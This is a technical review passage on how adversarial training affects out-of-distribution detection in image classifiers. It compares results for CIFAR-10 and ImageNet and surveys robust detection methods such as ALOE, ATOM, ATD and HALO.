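Adversarial training that perturbs only labelled training images usually has little effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection at small perturbation radii and makes it worse at large ones. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without perturbations had an average AUROC of about 88.9% over 21 detectors. The average stayed within about a point of that up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, then fell to about 74.5% at a radius of 5. These results run against several earlier arguments that adversarial training would improve detection.

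### Reasons to expect a benefit

Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly as the image changes. Croce and colleagues confirmed this by comparing ordinary and robust networks of the same architecture. An ordinary network's confidence can jump from low to high over a tiny distance, so an unfamiliar image may get high confidence by accident. A smoother network should have fewer of these jumps, but smoothness does not make confidence low on unfamiliar images. It also limits how far confidence can fall. If confidence changes by at most s per unit of distance, then confidence on an unfamiliar image at distance D from a training image can be at most sD lower than on that training image.

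Robust networks also tend to be less confident, as the calibration results of Croce and colleagues showed. A general drop in confidence doesn't by itself improve detection, which needs confidence to fall more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. With two classes, dividing every logit by the same constant never changes which of two images gets the higher maximum softmax probability. With more classes, it can change the order, but not in a way that reliably favours detection.

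Better calibration does not guarantee better detection either. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, raising the ℓ2 training radius from 0 to 0.5 lowered a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.5% to 1.6%, but its average AUROC fell from 88.9% to 87.5%.

Another argument that adversarial training should help detection is that it brings networks closer to human perception. Tsipras and colleagues observed that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks look much more like the pictured object than those of ordinary networks do. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. A network that recognizes dogs by their outline should be less likely to mistake gravel for a dog. Krumpl and colleagues' collection allows an indirect check, since it includes ImageNet networks trained to rely mainly on shape, mainly on texture, or on both. Their average AUROCs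 were 88.3%, 89.0% and 87.7%. These differences mean little with only one network of each kind, but they don't suggest that relying on shape helps.

The last argument treats the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns each image an energy that is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One* (2020), Grathwohl and colleagues point out that a classifier's logits z_k(x) can also define a probability density over images,

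p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The logarithm of the sum could then serve as a familiarity score. Adversarial training seems to help here because it shapes the logits around each training image as well as at the image itself.

But cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same class probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, although the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials rises from 2.4 to 12.4. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits leaves its loss unchanged, and if that amount varies smoothly from image to image, the loss gradient and the PGD perturbation also stay the same. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training therefore determines the density, which Grathwohl and colleagues trained with a separate term.

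### High confidence far from the training data

Even a classifier that behaves well near its training data can be very confident far away from it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019). A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant:

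z(x) = Vx + a.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves along a straight line away from the origin, crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region for good. There, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j),

where v_k is row k of V. For almost every x, the first term grows without limit for some class k compared with every other class, so the probability of that class approaches 1. The only condition is that no region has two identical rows in V.

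For example, the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) assigns the label +1 a probability of 0.69 at (0.5, 0.2) and 0.9997 at (5, 2), which is ten times as far from the origin. After the adversarial weight update described earlier, the probability at (5, 2) rises slightly to 0.9999.

Adversarial training cannot remove this behaviour, because it changes the weights but the network remains piecewise linear. The inner loop controls the output only within the perturbation radius of the training images, and the theorem applies to whatever linear piece extends beyond them. With gentler slopes, confidence still rises, but over a longer distance. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires a logit margin of 4.6. A margin that starts at zero reaches that value after 46 units of distance if it grows by 0.1 per unit, and after 460 if it grows by 0.01.

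The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it does not prove that any real photograph gets a high probability. Pixel values are at most 1, and two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55.4 apart in ℓ2 distance. If a two-class network's margin changed by at most 0.01 per unit of distance, its margins for any two images would differ by at most 0.55. The network could never become very confident within that range, but it also could not separate cats from dogs. Limiting how fast the margin changes is therefore not enough to make a network uncertain about unfamiliar images and confident about familiar ones. The remedy in Hein and colleagues' paper is to also train the network to be uncertain away from the data.

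### Results on CIFAR-10

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without PGD adversarial training at radius 8/255, and tested it with several detectors on 1,000 images from each of six OOD sets. One detector, ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, divides the resulting logits by a constant, and uses the maximum softmax probability as the score. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and measures how far the image's features lie from the nearest one. Two other detectors, outlier exposure and Network Agnostophobia, train the classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier images.

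The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts, with ordinary training and then with adversarial training. VOC12 is a set of photographs of everyday objects.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2% → 77.9% | 17.8% → 65.3% | 24.7% → 72.8% | 13.3% → 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9% → 9.4% | 10.8% → 63.5% | 7.3% → 46.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
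| Outlier exposure | 18.5% → 71.9% | 23.4% → 68.7% | 31.1% → 68.6% | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6% → 55.2% | 25.3% → 61.4% | 22.2% → 58.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

All four detectors became much worse at rejecting photographs. The results on noise are less consistent. Adversarial training may not be the only cause of the failures on noise, since outlier exposure also accepted 99.5% of Gaussian noise images when Song and colleagues used an ordinarily trained DenseNet.

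Adversarial training seemed to help when an attacker altered the OOD images within 8/255. ODIN's FPR95 on attacked VOC12 images was 100% with the ordinary network and 46.8% with the adversarially trained one. But with the adversarially trained network, ODIN accepted 65.3% of the images when there was no attack. Since an attacker can leave an image unchanged, the worst-case FPR95 for that network is at least 65.3%.

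The attack did badly by this measure because it was trying both to get the image past the detector and to make the classifier predict a chosen class. The share of VOC12 images that achieved both fell from 100% to 21.7%, which is a better measure of what adversarial training gained. A detector based on an autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs images, doesn't use the classifier, yet its FPR95 on attacked VOC12 images fell from 88.2% to 55.6% when the classifier was adversarially trained. Presumably the attack had to use more of its limited perturbation on the classifier, leaving less for the detector. *HALO* (2025) argues from a two-dimensional example that adversarial training for classification is not enough to protect a detector, and that training must also include attacks on outliers, as the methods in the next section do.

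Song and colleagues tested a single radius, while Croce and colleagues looked for the same effect in all the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in their collection, scoring images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and Textures by maximum softmax probability. Various robust training methods gave lower AUROC than ordinary training. Extra training data improved detection in ordinary networks but did not improve it similarly in robust ones. Networks trained for ℓ2 robustness detected OOD images about as well as ordinary networks. The only network in the collection that did better than ordinary training was explicitly trained for OOD detection under attack.

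### ImageNet networks trained at different radii

The CIFAR-10 comparisons don't isolate the effect of the radius, because the networks also differ in architecture, data and training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet alone. They used 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets. Fifteen of the networks follow the same PGD recipe, from Salman and colleagues, at different radii. One of the fifteen has a radius of zero, so it is a good control.

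The table gives results for most of these networks. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all detectors and test sets.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.01 | 75.7% | 3.0% | 88.5% | 44.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.6% | 2.7% | 88.9% | 43.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.9% | 2.2% | 88.5% | 44.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.2% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 47.0% |
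| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 48.1% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 1.2% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.1% | 2.8% | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.1% | 4.8% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 8.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.6% | 13.3% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

No radius in the table improved on the control. Up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the AUROCs differ by less than half a point and show no steady trend. Each radius has only one network, so these differences could be chance. For corruption robustness on ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues used ℓ2 radii no larger than 0.2, so training of that kind should reduce OOD detection performance only slightly.

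On ImageNet, the norm seems to affect detection less than the strength of the training does. Networks trained at ℓ∞ radius 4/255 and ℓ2 radius 3 have similar clean accuracy and AUROCs, as do those trained at ℓ∞ radius 1/255 and ℓ2 radius 1. This may explain the difference between norms on CIFAR-10. The standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is a much tighter limit than the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so ℓ2 networks may have kept their detection ability because their training was milder.

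Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, also studied ImageNet classifiers, including ones adversarially trained at eight radii. They concluded that researchers should treat the architecture and training regime as part of a detection method, because some detectors almost fail on one network and are the best choice for another. Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The type of OOD set accounted for another 34%.

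### Which detectors suffer most

On adversarially trained classifiers, detectors that score an image by the classifier's confidence lose the most performance. Krumpl and colleagues plotted AUROC against clean accuracy for each detector. Among networks with below-ordinary accuracy, most of which are adversarially trained, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for maximum softmax probability and for GEN, a score based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread. The slope was modest for KNN, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image, and for fDBD, which uses the distance from the features to the decision boundaries.

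Confidence scores are less effective partly because they don't reliably separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues separated the familiar images by whether the network had classified them correctly, and measured AUROCs over the 56 networks. GRAM compares the correlations between an image's features at several layers with those found on training images.

| Detector | Correctly classified against OOD | Misclassified against OOD | Correctly classified against misclassified |
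|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM recognizes in-distribution images equally well whether or not the classifier labels them correctly, so additional classification errors do not directly worsen its out-of-distribution detection. For the same reason, it does no better than chance at detecting those errors. Maximum softmax probability is better at detecting errors, but its out-of-distribution detection directly suffers when the classifier makes more of them.

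SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations, had the best average rank over all 56 networks, but its results varied widely with the training method. SCALE and similar detectors rely on activation patterns typical of plain training. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors such as KNN and GRAM for networks with unusual training, which include adversarially trained networks.

The choice of training method mattered more for images very different from photographs, such as handwritten digits, clothing icons and synthetic test images, than for new kinds of object. This fits Song and colleagues' results on noise, where ODIN went from rejecting most images to accepting nearly all of them.

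### Lost accuracy, compressed confidence and overlapping features

AUROC falls together with clean accuracy in the ImageNet table, but lost accuracy explains only a small part of the fall directly. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so for a network with clean accuracy A,

AUROC = A × AUROC(correct) + (1 − A) × AUROC(misclassified).

Between radius 0 and ℓ2 radius 5, accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 56.2%. If the AUROC for maximum softmax probability had stayed at 90.7% for correctly classified images and 67.7% for misclassified ones, the overall AUROC would have dropped 4.5 points, from 85.2% to 80.6%. Over all 21 detectors, the AUROC gap between correctly classified and misclassified images averages about 10 points, so the larger share of mistakes would lower the AUROC by about 2 points. The actual drop was more than 14 points. Most of it must come from worse separation within each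 group, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the AUROCs for the two groups rise and fall together.

Results from other training methods confirm that accuracy alone does not determine how well a network detects out-of-distribution inputs. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had a clean accuracy of 60.2% and an average AUROC of 84.7%. The network trained at ℓ2 radius 3 was more accurate, at 62.9%, but its AUROC was almost 5 points lower. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the modern TorchVision 2 recipe, reached 80.9% accuracy but had an AUROC of only 74.3%, about the same as the network trained at ℓ2 radius 5. Not every comparison shows extra harm from adversarial training. A network trained with diffusion-like noise had 67.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 84.2%, close to that of the network trained at 2/255.

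Adversarial training also weakens detection by compressing confidence. Krumpl and colleagues state that it narrows the margins between logits. If familiar images score between 0.3 and 0.6 instead of between 0.8 and 1, there is less room to separate them from unfamiliar ones. Detection gets worse when the scores of familiar images fall further than those of unfamiliar images, so that the two ranges overlap. Uniform compression would not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

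They examined this overlap in networks trained with MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images, and with TorchVision 2, which uses both. In these networks, the highest logit varied less, and its values for ImageNet photographs overlapped more with its values for the animals and plants of iNaturalist. FPR95 for this score rose from 30.6% with plain training to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2. They did not repeat the analysis for adversarially trained networks, so compressed logits are a plausible but unmeasured explanation for those networks.

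Song and colleagues' results also point to overlapping features. The Mahalanobis detector uses features, not class probabilities, so compressed confidence cannot explain why its FPR95 on VOC12 rose from 10.8% to 63.5%. In their two-dimensional map of the last convolutional layer's features, CIFAR-10 images formed clearly separate groups in the ordinary network but overlapped considerably with OOD images in the adversarially trained one. Such maps distort distances and are weak evidence on their own, but this one is consistent with the detector's failure.

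A likely reason for the overlap is that adversarial training discourages brittle features, some of which may distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. The network never sees unfamiliar objects during training, so nothing encourages it to keep those features. Rotation prediction, by contrast, requires the network to extract more information about each image, and it improved detection. The Mahalanobis results also qualify Krumpl and colleagues' finding that distance-based scores hold up better, because distances between features don't help much once the features overlap.

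### Perturbing images at test time

Perturbations can also improve detection when a detector applies them to the test image. ODIN does this by raising the classifier's confidence. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do the reverse. Their method, PRO, tries to lower the confidence, on the observation that it falls further for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. If g(x) is an existing score, such as the maximum softmax probability, the new score is

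g*(x) = min_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} g(x + δ).

To approximate the minimum, PRO starts from the unaltered image, repeatedly takes a step of size ε against the sign of the score's gradient, and returns the lowest score found after any step. The published algorithm doesn't project the image back, so several steps can move it beyond the radius in the formula. For example, if a cat and an unfamiliar fox both start with a score of 0.9, and the search lowers the cat's score to 0.85 and the fox's to 0.6, a threshold can then separate them.

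Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training should improve detection because it keeps confidence high around familiar images. If the average worst-case cross-entropy on familiar images is below E, the average highest class probability after the worst perturbation is above exp(−E), because the highest class probability is at least the probability of the true class. A loss of 0.5, for example, guarantees an average of at least about 0.61. The bound does not cover unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues expect the scores of these images to remain fragile because training does not include them.

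Song and colleagues' attacks give some reason to doubt this. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images made it much harder to push unfamiliar images into a chosen class, which suggests some of its stability carries over to such images. If it does, the difference PRO exploits could shrink.

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish how well PGD-trained classifiers detect OOD inputs, because the robust networks they tested were apparently not trained with PGD. They call these networks adversarially trained, but took them mainly from RobustBench's list of networks robust to common corruptions. Their main example uses learning rate rewinding (LRR), a technique for compressing networks. The table compares its results with those of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets.

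| Detector | Ordinary, FPR95 | Ordinary, AUROC | LRR, FPR95 | LRR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.2% | 89.8% | 32.9% | 91.6% |
| The same with PRO | 31.4% | 90.1% | 26.4% | 91.6% |
| GEN | 41.0% | 90.3% | 42.9% | 92.1% |
| The same with PRO | 29.6% | 91.8% | 19.8% | 95.0% |
| KNN | 27.5% | 92.2% | 30.0% | 93.3% |
| ODIN | 63.8% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 78.8% |

PRO halved GEN's FPR95 on the LRR network and made GEN better than KNN, which was the best detector on the ordinary network. ODIN did worse than maximum softmax probability on both networks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ODIN raising confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes, while confidence on familiar images has little room to rise.

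PRO helps less as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability on near-OOD images by less than a point. On ImageNet, it helped somewhat with near-OOD images but not with far-OOD ones, and detectors that modify activations did better. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation shifts the scores of in-distribution images more in networks with more classes, which leaves PRO less of a difference to use. PGD-trained ImageNet networks might keep those scores steadier, but Krumpl and colleagues found that they separate in-distribution from OOD images less well to begin with.

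### Corrupted images of familiar objects

A detector that works well on clean photographs may reject familiar objects when noise or snow lowers their scores. Suppose a threshold of 0.7 accepts 95% of clean images. If the classifier correctly labels a snowy dog with a probability of 0.6, the detector still rejects the image, so the classifier's robustness to snow doesn't help. Corruption can also make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that blur and geometric changes to VOC12 and ImageNet pictures raised the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 about fivefold, though the same changes made digits slightly easier to reject.

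Zhu and colleagues favour failure detection, in which a detector should accept a corrupted image only if the classifier labels it correctly. This rule also changes how detectors compare on clean images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 27.5 points worse than GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, when detectors were supposed to accept all validation images. Its FPR95 was 16.6 points better than GradNorm's when they were supposed to accept only correctly classified images.

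The rule penalizes adversarially trained networks less than the usual test does. These networks misclassify more clean images, and the usual test penalizes a detector for giving those images low scores, even though a user would probably want to reject them. The rule would remove the part of the AUROC loss that comes directly from the extra mistakes, but not the larger part, which comes from worse separation among correctly classified images. A network trained at a small radius should also have fewer noisy images to reject, because it classifies more of them correctly, but more foggy images to reject, because small-radius training lowers accuracy on fog.

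Many newer detectors do badly on corrupted images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training data dropped to an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than guessing. The features of familiar and unfamiliar images still differed, but along a direction that changed with the corruption.

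Their method, DART, follows that direction during use. It keeps two reference points in feature space, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones, and scores each image by

score = d_O / (d_I + d_O),

where d_I and d_O are its distances from the familiar and unfamiliar points. An image at distances 2 and 6 scores 0.75. DART first sorts a batch of images by maximum softmax probability and averages the features of each group to get the two points. For each later batch, it sorts the images by the new score and moves the points towards the new averages. It also checks regularly whether the two points have swapped places. The final score averages over several layers, since blur and noise disturb different ones.

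On ImageNet, DART's AUROC was higher than the other detectors' by at least 9.0 points on corrupted images and 5.1 points on clean ones. The main tests were favourable to DART because every batch had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, with the same corruption applied to both. DART needs no retraining, so it could in principle work with an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 network used AugMix instead. DART also depends on features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and adversarial training at large radii appears to weaken that separation.

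## Adversarial training that also perturbs outliers

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images, which ordinary adversarial training does not include, and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. Several methods combine the two by also running the inner loop of adversarial training on the outliers, to find small changes that make the classifier confident about them. When nobody attacks the detector, most of the benefit comes from the outlier images themselves. Perturbing the outliers becomes necessary under attack, but several of these methods still do worse than chance at a radius of 8/255.

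### The two-part loss

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, introduced a simple version called ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). Its loss has one part for familiar images and one for outliers:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D_in} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ × E_{x′∼D_out} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} U(θ, x′ + δ) ]

The first part is ordinary PGD adversarial training. In the second, D_out is the collection of outliers, λ is a weight (0.5 in the experiments), and U measures how far the output is from equal probabilities for all K classes:

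U = −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x′ + δ)

With ten classes, U reaches its minimum of 2.30 when every class has a probability of 0.1. It rises to 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each.

The two inner loops can push the logits in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to cat, dog and horse. If the image is a cat, the attack lowers the cat logit, as in ordinary PGD training. If the image is an outlier, such as a fox, the gradient of U with respect to the logits is each probability minus 1/3, or (0.34, −0.09, −0.24). The attack therefore raises the cat logit, strengthening the classifier's existing preference. This gradient is zero when the probabilities are equal, which is one reason to start from a random perturbation.

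One training step of ALOE runs as follows.

1. Draw 64 labelled images and 128 outliers.
2. Run the usual inner loop on each labelled image to raise the loss for the true label.
3. Run the same loop on each outlier, but to raise U.
4. Add the average loss on the labelled images to λ times the average U on the outliers, and update the weights to lower the sum.

With two outliers for every labelled image, the inner loop processes three times as many images as in ordinary adversarial training. After training, the detector can still use a standard score such as the maximum softmax probability.

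### Why robust classification does not give robust detection

An attacker can fool a detector into rejecting a familiar image or accepting an unfamiliar one. *HALO* illustrates the difference with points in a plane. Each of two classes fills a square 3 units wide, and the outliers fill two more squares, at the upper left and lower right. The ℓ∞ radius is 1.5, so attacked points stay within their original square enlarged by 1.5 on every side. The enlarged squares don't overlap, so a classifier and detector can both be perfect even under attack.

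Four small networks were trained on these points, all with outlier exposure. The network trained without perturbations made no errors on unaltered points, but attacks could push some points across both the boundary between classes and the boundary of the accepted region. Perturbing only the class points gave correct labels throughout the enlarged class squares, but some attacked outliers were still accepted. Perturbing only the outliers led the network to reject attacked outliers but left the class points vulnerable. The network trained with both kinds of perturbation made no errors.

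For example, an attack can move an outlier from (−4, 4) to (−2.5, 2.5). That point lies outside both the outlier squares and the enlarged class squares, so training on perturbed class points and unperturbed outliers never includes it. The network's output there depends on how it happens to generalize from the training points.

In the example, the classes and outliers are at least 4 units apart. If they were less than 3 units apart, which is twice the perturbation radius, an attacker could move a familiar point and an outlier to the same place, and no detector could classify both correctly. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this conflict in a similar example, where perturbing the familiar points widened the accepted region around them and perturbing the outliers narrowed it.

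### ACET, RATIO and ATOM

Hein and colleagues proposed the earliest of these methods, ACET, as a remedy alongside their theorem on overconfidence far from the data. ACET perturbs the outliers but not the familiar images. RATIO, from Augustin, Meinke and Hein, perturbs both. *HALO* describes its loss as the same as ALOE's, but with an ℓ2 limit instead of an ℓ∞ limit.

ATOM changes which outliers the network trains on, selecting informative ones near the detector's boundary and perturbing some of them. Many images in a large collection are so unlike the familiar classes that the network soon rejects them easily, and further training on them helps little. ATOM also adds an extra class for outliers, and the detector rejects an image if the probability of that class is high enough.

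Like ACET, ATOM leaves familiar images unperturbed, and its results match the two-dimensional example. In *HALO*'s tests on CIFAR-10, ATOM's average AUROC was 96.7% without an attack and 64.6% when only the OOD images were attacked at 8/255. It fell to 9.5% when only the familiar images were attacked.

### Generated outliers

A fixed collection of outliers cannot cover every input a detector might receive, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), generates more. It starts from the features of a robust classifier trained with HAT, a variant of TRADES. A small generator network turns random numbers into artificial features. A second small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the features of familiar images from those of outliers, while the generator learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as familiar.

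The discriminator trains on perturbed familiar images, perturbed photographs of food, and the generated features. ATD doesn't perturb the generated features, because the generator already makes them hard to reject. In a version that generated whole images, perturbing those images as well slightly lowered AUROC.

DROCC (deep robust one-class classification), which Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes its outliers by gradient ascent from normal data. It needs examples of only one normal class. From each normal point x, an inner loop looks for a point some distance away that the detector wrongly accepts, and training then labels that point abnormal:

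min_θ E_x [ ℓ(x, normal) + μ × max_{r ≤ ‖h‖₂ ≤ γr} ℓ(x + h, abnormal) ]

Here ℓ is the detector's loss, μ is a weight, and the projection keeps the length of h between r and γr. The inner loop in DROCC produces negative examples, whereas in PGD adversarial training it produces hard positives, which are perturbed images that keep their labels although the classifier tends to get them wrong.

The two cases differ only in their distance from the original, so DROCC depends on choosing r well. In photographs, distance is a poor measure of whether the content has changed. Measurements by Kireev and colleagues show that common corruptions can move an image far from the original, but they usually leave the same object in it. A detector trained to reject everything beyond a small r could reject these corrupted images too.

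### The 2022 re-evaluation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier tests had made these defences look much stronger than they were. ALOE's main results were for a radius of only 1/255, and ATOM was tested only against attacks on OOD images. OSAD, which adds denoising layers to the classifier, was tested against attacks on its class predictions, not on its detection score. Its AUROC was 81.3% under an attack on the classifier but 54.4% under an attack on the detector.

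They therefore attacked the detection scores directly at a radius of 8/255 and trained the defences at the same radius. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets. The first four methods use the maximum softmax probability, and the other two use their own scores.

| Training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
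| The same with unperturbed outliers | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When both sets were attacked, every earlier defence scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best, HAT with a different detection score, reached 41.5%. Several did better than chance when only one set was attacked, so the paper's main finding that almost all of them fail depends on attacking both.

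AUROC under a double attack is a severe measure because it is the chance that the lowest score an attacker can give a random familiar image is above the highest score the attacker can give a random OOD image. A detector that gave every image the same score would get 50%, because no attack could change its scores. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on only one of the two sets more realistic. AUROC also depends on the attack radius. At 4/255, HAT's best AUROC under the double attack was 63.3%.

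ATD did much better than the others, even though it was tested with 100 attack steps and most of the earlier defences with 10. When both sets were attacked, its AUROC was 68.8% under AutoAttack, almost the same as under PGD. But *HALO* points out that ATD's feature extractor was trained on extra pseudo-labelled images, which the competing methods did not have.

### HALO and a common test

HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection) applies the idea of TRADES to both parts of the loss. Its losses on a familiar image x and an outlier x′ are

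ℓ_in = −ln p_y(x) + β × max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + γ × L(x + 2δ, ỹ)

ℓ_out = KL(p(x′) ‖ u) + β × max_δ KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ))

where u gives every class the same probability. The full loss is ℓ_in + η × ℓ_out, with β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2 by default. The inner loop has the same formula for both kinds of image. As training makes the output confident on familiar images and even on outliers, the worst change comes to mean lower confidence on the familiar images and higher confidence on the outliers.

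The last term of ℓ_in, the "helper", comes from HAT. It trains the network to give x + 2δ the label ỹ that an ordinary classifier gives x + δ. This discourages stability far beyond the radius, which would lower clean accuracy. With β adjusted to keep adversarial accuracy at about 47%, the helper raised clean accuracy from 83.4% to 84.2%, AUROC without an attack from 90.2% to 92.0%, and AUROC under the double attack from 58.8% to 60.4%. A similar term for outliers made detection worse.

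*HALO* also compares the methods under one protocol, without the extra pseudo-labelled images for ATD. Most use the same small network, a ResNet-18. The table shows AUROC averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255. The last column leaves MNIST out of the average.

| Training | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, without MNIST |
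|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| TRADES, no outliers | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 48.6% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% | 39.6% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% | 58.8% |

ATD's advantage over TRADES under the double attack comes entirely from MNIST's handwritten digits, where ATD scored 95.5%. It did worse than TRADES, which uses no outliers, on the other five sets. Extra data also explains part of ATD's earlier success. When ATD and HALO both trained with pseudo-labelled images, on a slightly different network and for longer, ATD averaged 59.1% under the double attack and HALO averaged 60.8%.

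HALO's tests are about as strong as those in the 2022 re-evaluation. They attack the detector's output directly and perturb both the in-distribution and OOD sets, at the same radius. AUROC barely changed between 40 and 120 attack steps, and gradient-free attacks and perturbations made for another model were less effective. HALO is only partly robust to these attacks. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 48.9% when both sets were attacked, slightly worse than chance.

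The choice of outliers may also have helped HALO on one of the six OOD test sets, which came from Tiny ImageNet, because HALO trained on related images. The classes did not overlap, but outlier exposure still separated that set from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.97%, compared with 90.6% for CIFAR-100.

Results for other familiar datasets vary widely. On German traffic signs, with Textures as the OOD set, HALO's AUROC was 99.8% without an attack and 94.3% under the double attack, compared with 93.8% and 59.5% for TRADES. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, HALO improved AUROC on unaltered images from 69.5% to 77.2%, but its AUROC under the double attack was 30.1%, within 0.1 points of TRADES. The number of classes doesn't explain most of this weakness, since HALO also did badly when trained on only 25 of the 100 classes.

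### Outlier images or perturbations

Because these methods add outliers and perturb them at the same time, the outlier images alone might produce the gains. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the two components separately. They attacked both in-distribution and OOD images with a radius of 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
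| Ordinary | 94.1% | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Outliers, no perturbations | 94.6% | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Perturbed familiar images, no outliers | 93.0% | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Perturbed familiar images, unperturbed outliers | 93.4% | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| ALOE, both perturbed | 93.9% | 98.3% | 91.3% |

The objection is right when there is no attack. Outlier exposure alone gave the highest AUROC, and perturbing the familiar images without adding outliers lowered it by more than 4 points. On CIFAR-100, ALOE scored 83.7% without an attack, 4 points below plain outlier exposure. The gap was wider in *HALO*'s comparison, which used a larger radius. Outlier exposure scored 96.6% on unaltered images there, and HALO scored 91.1%.

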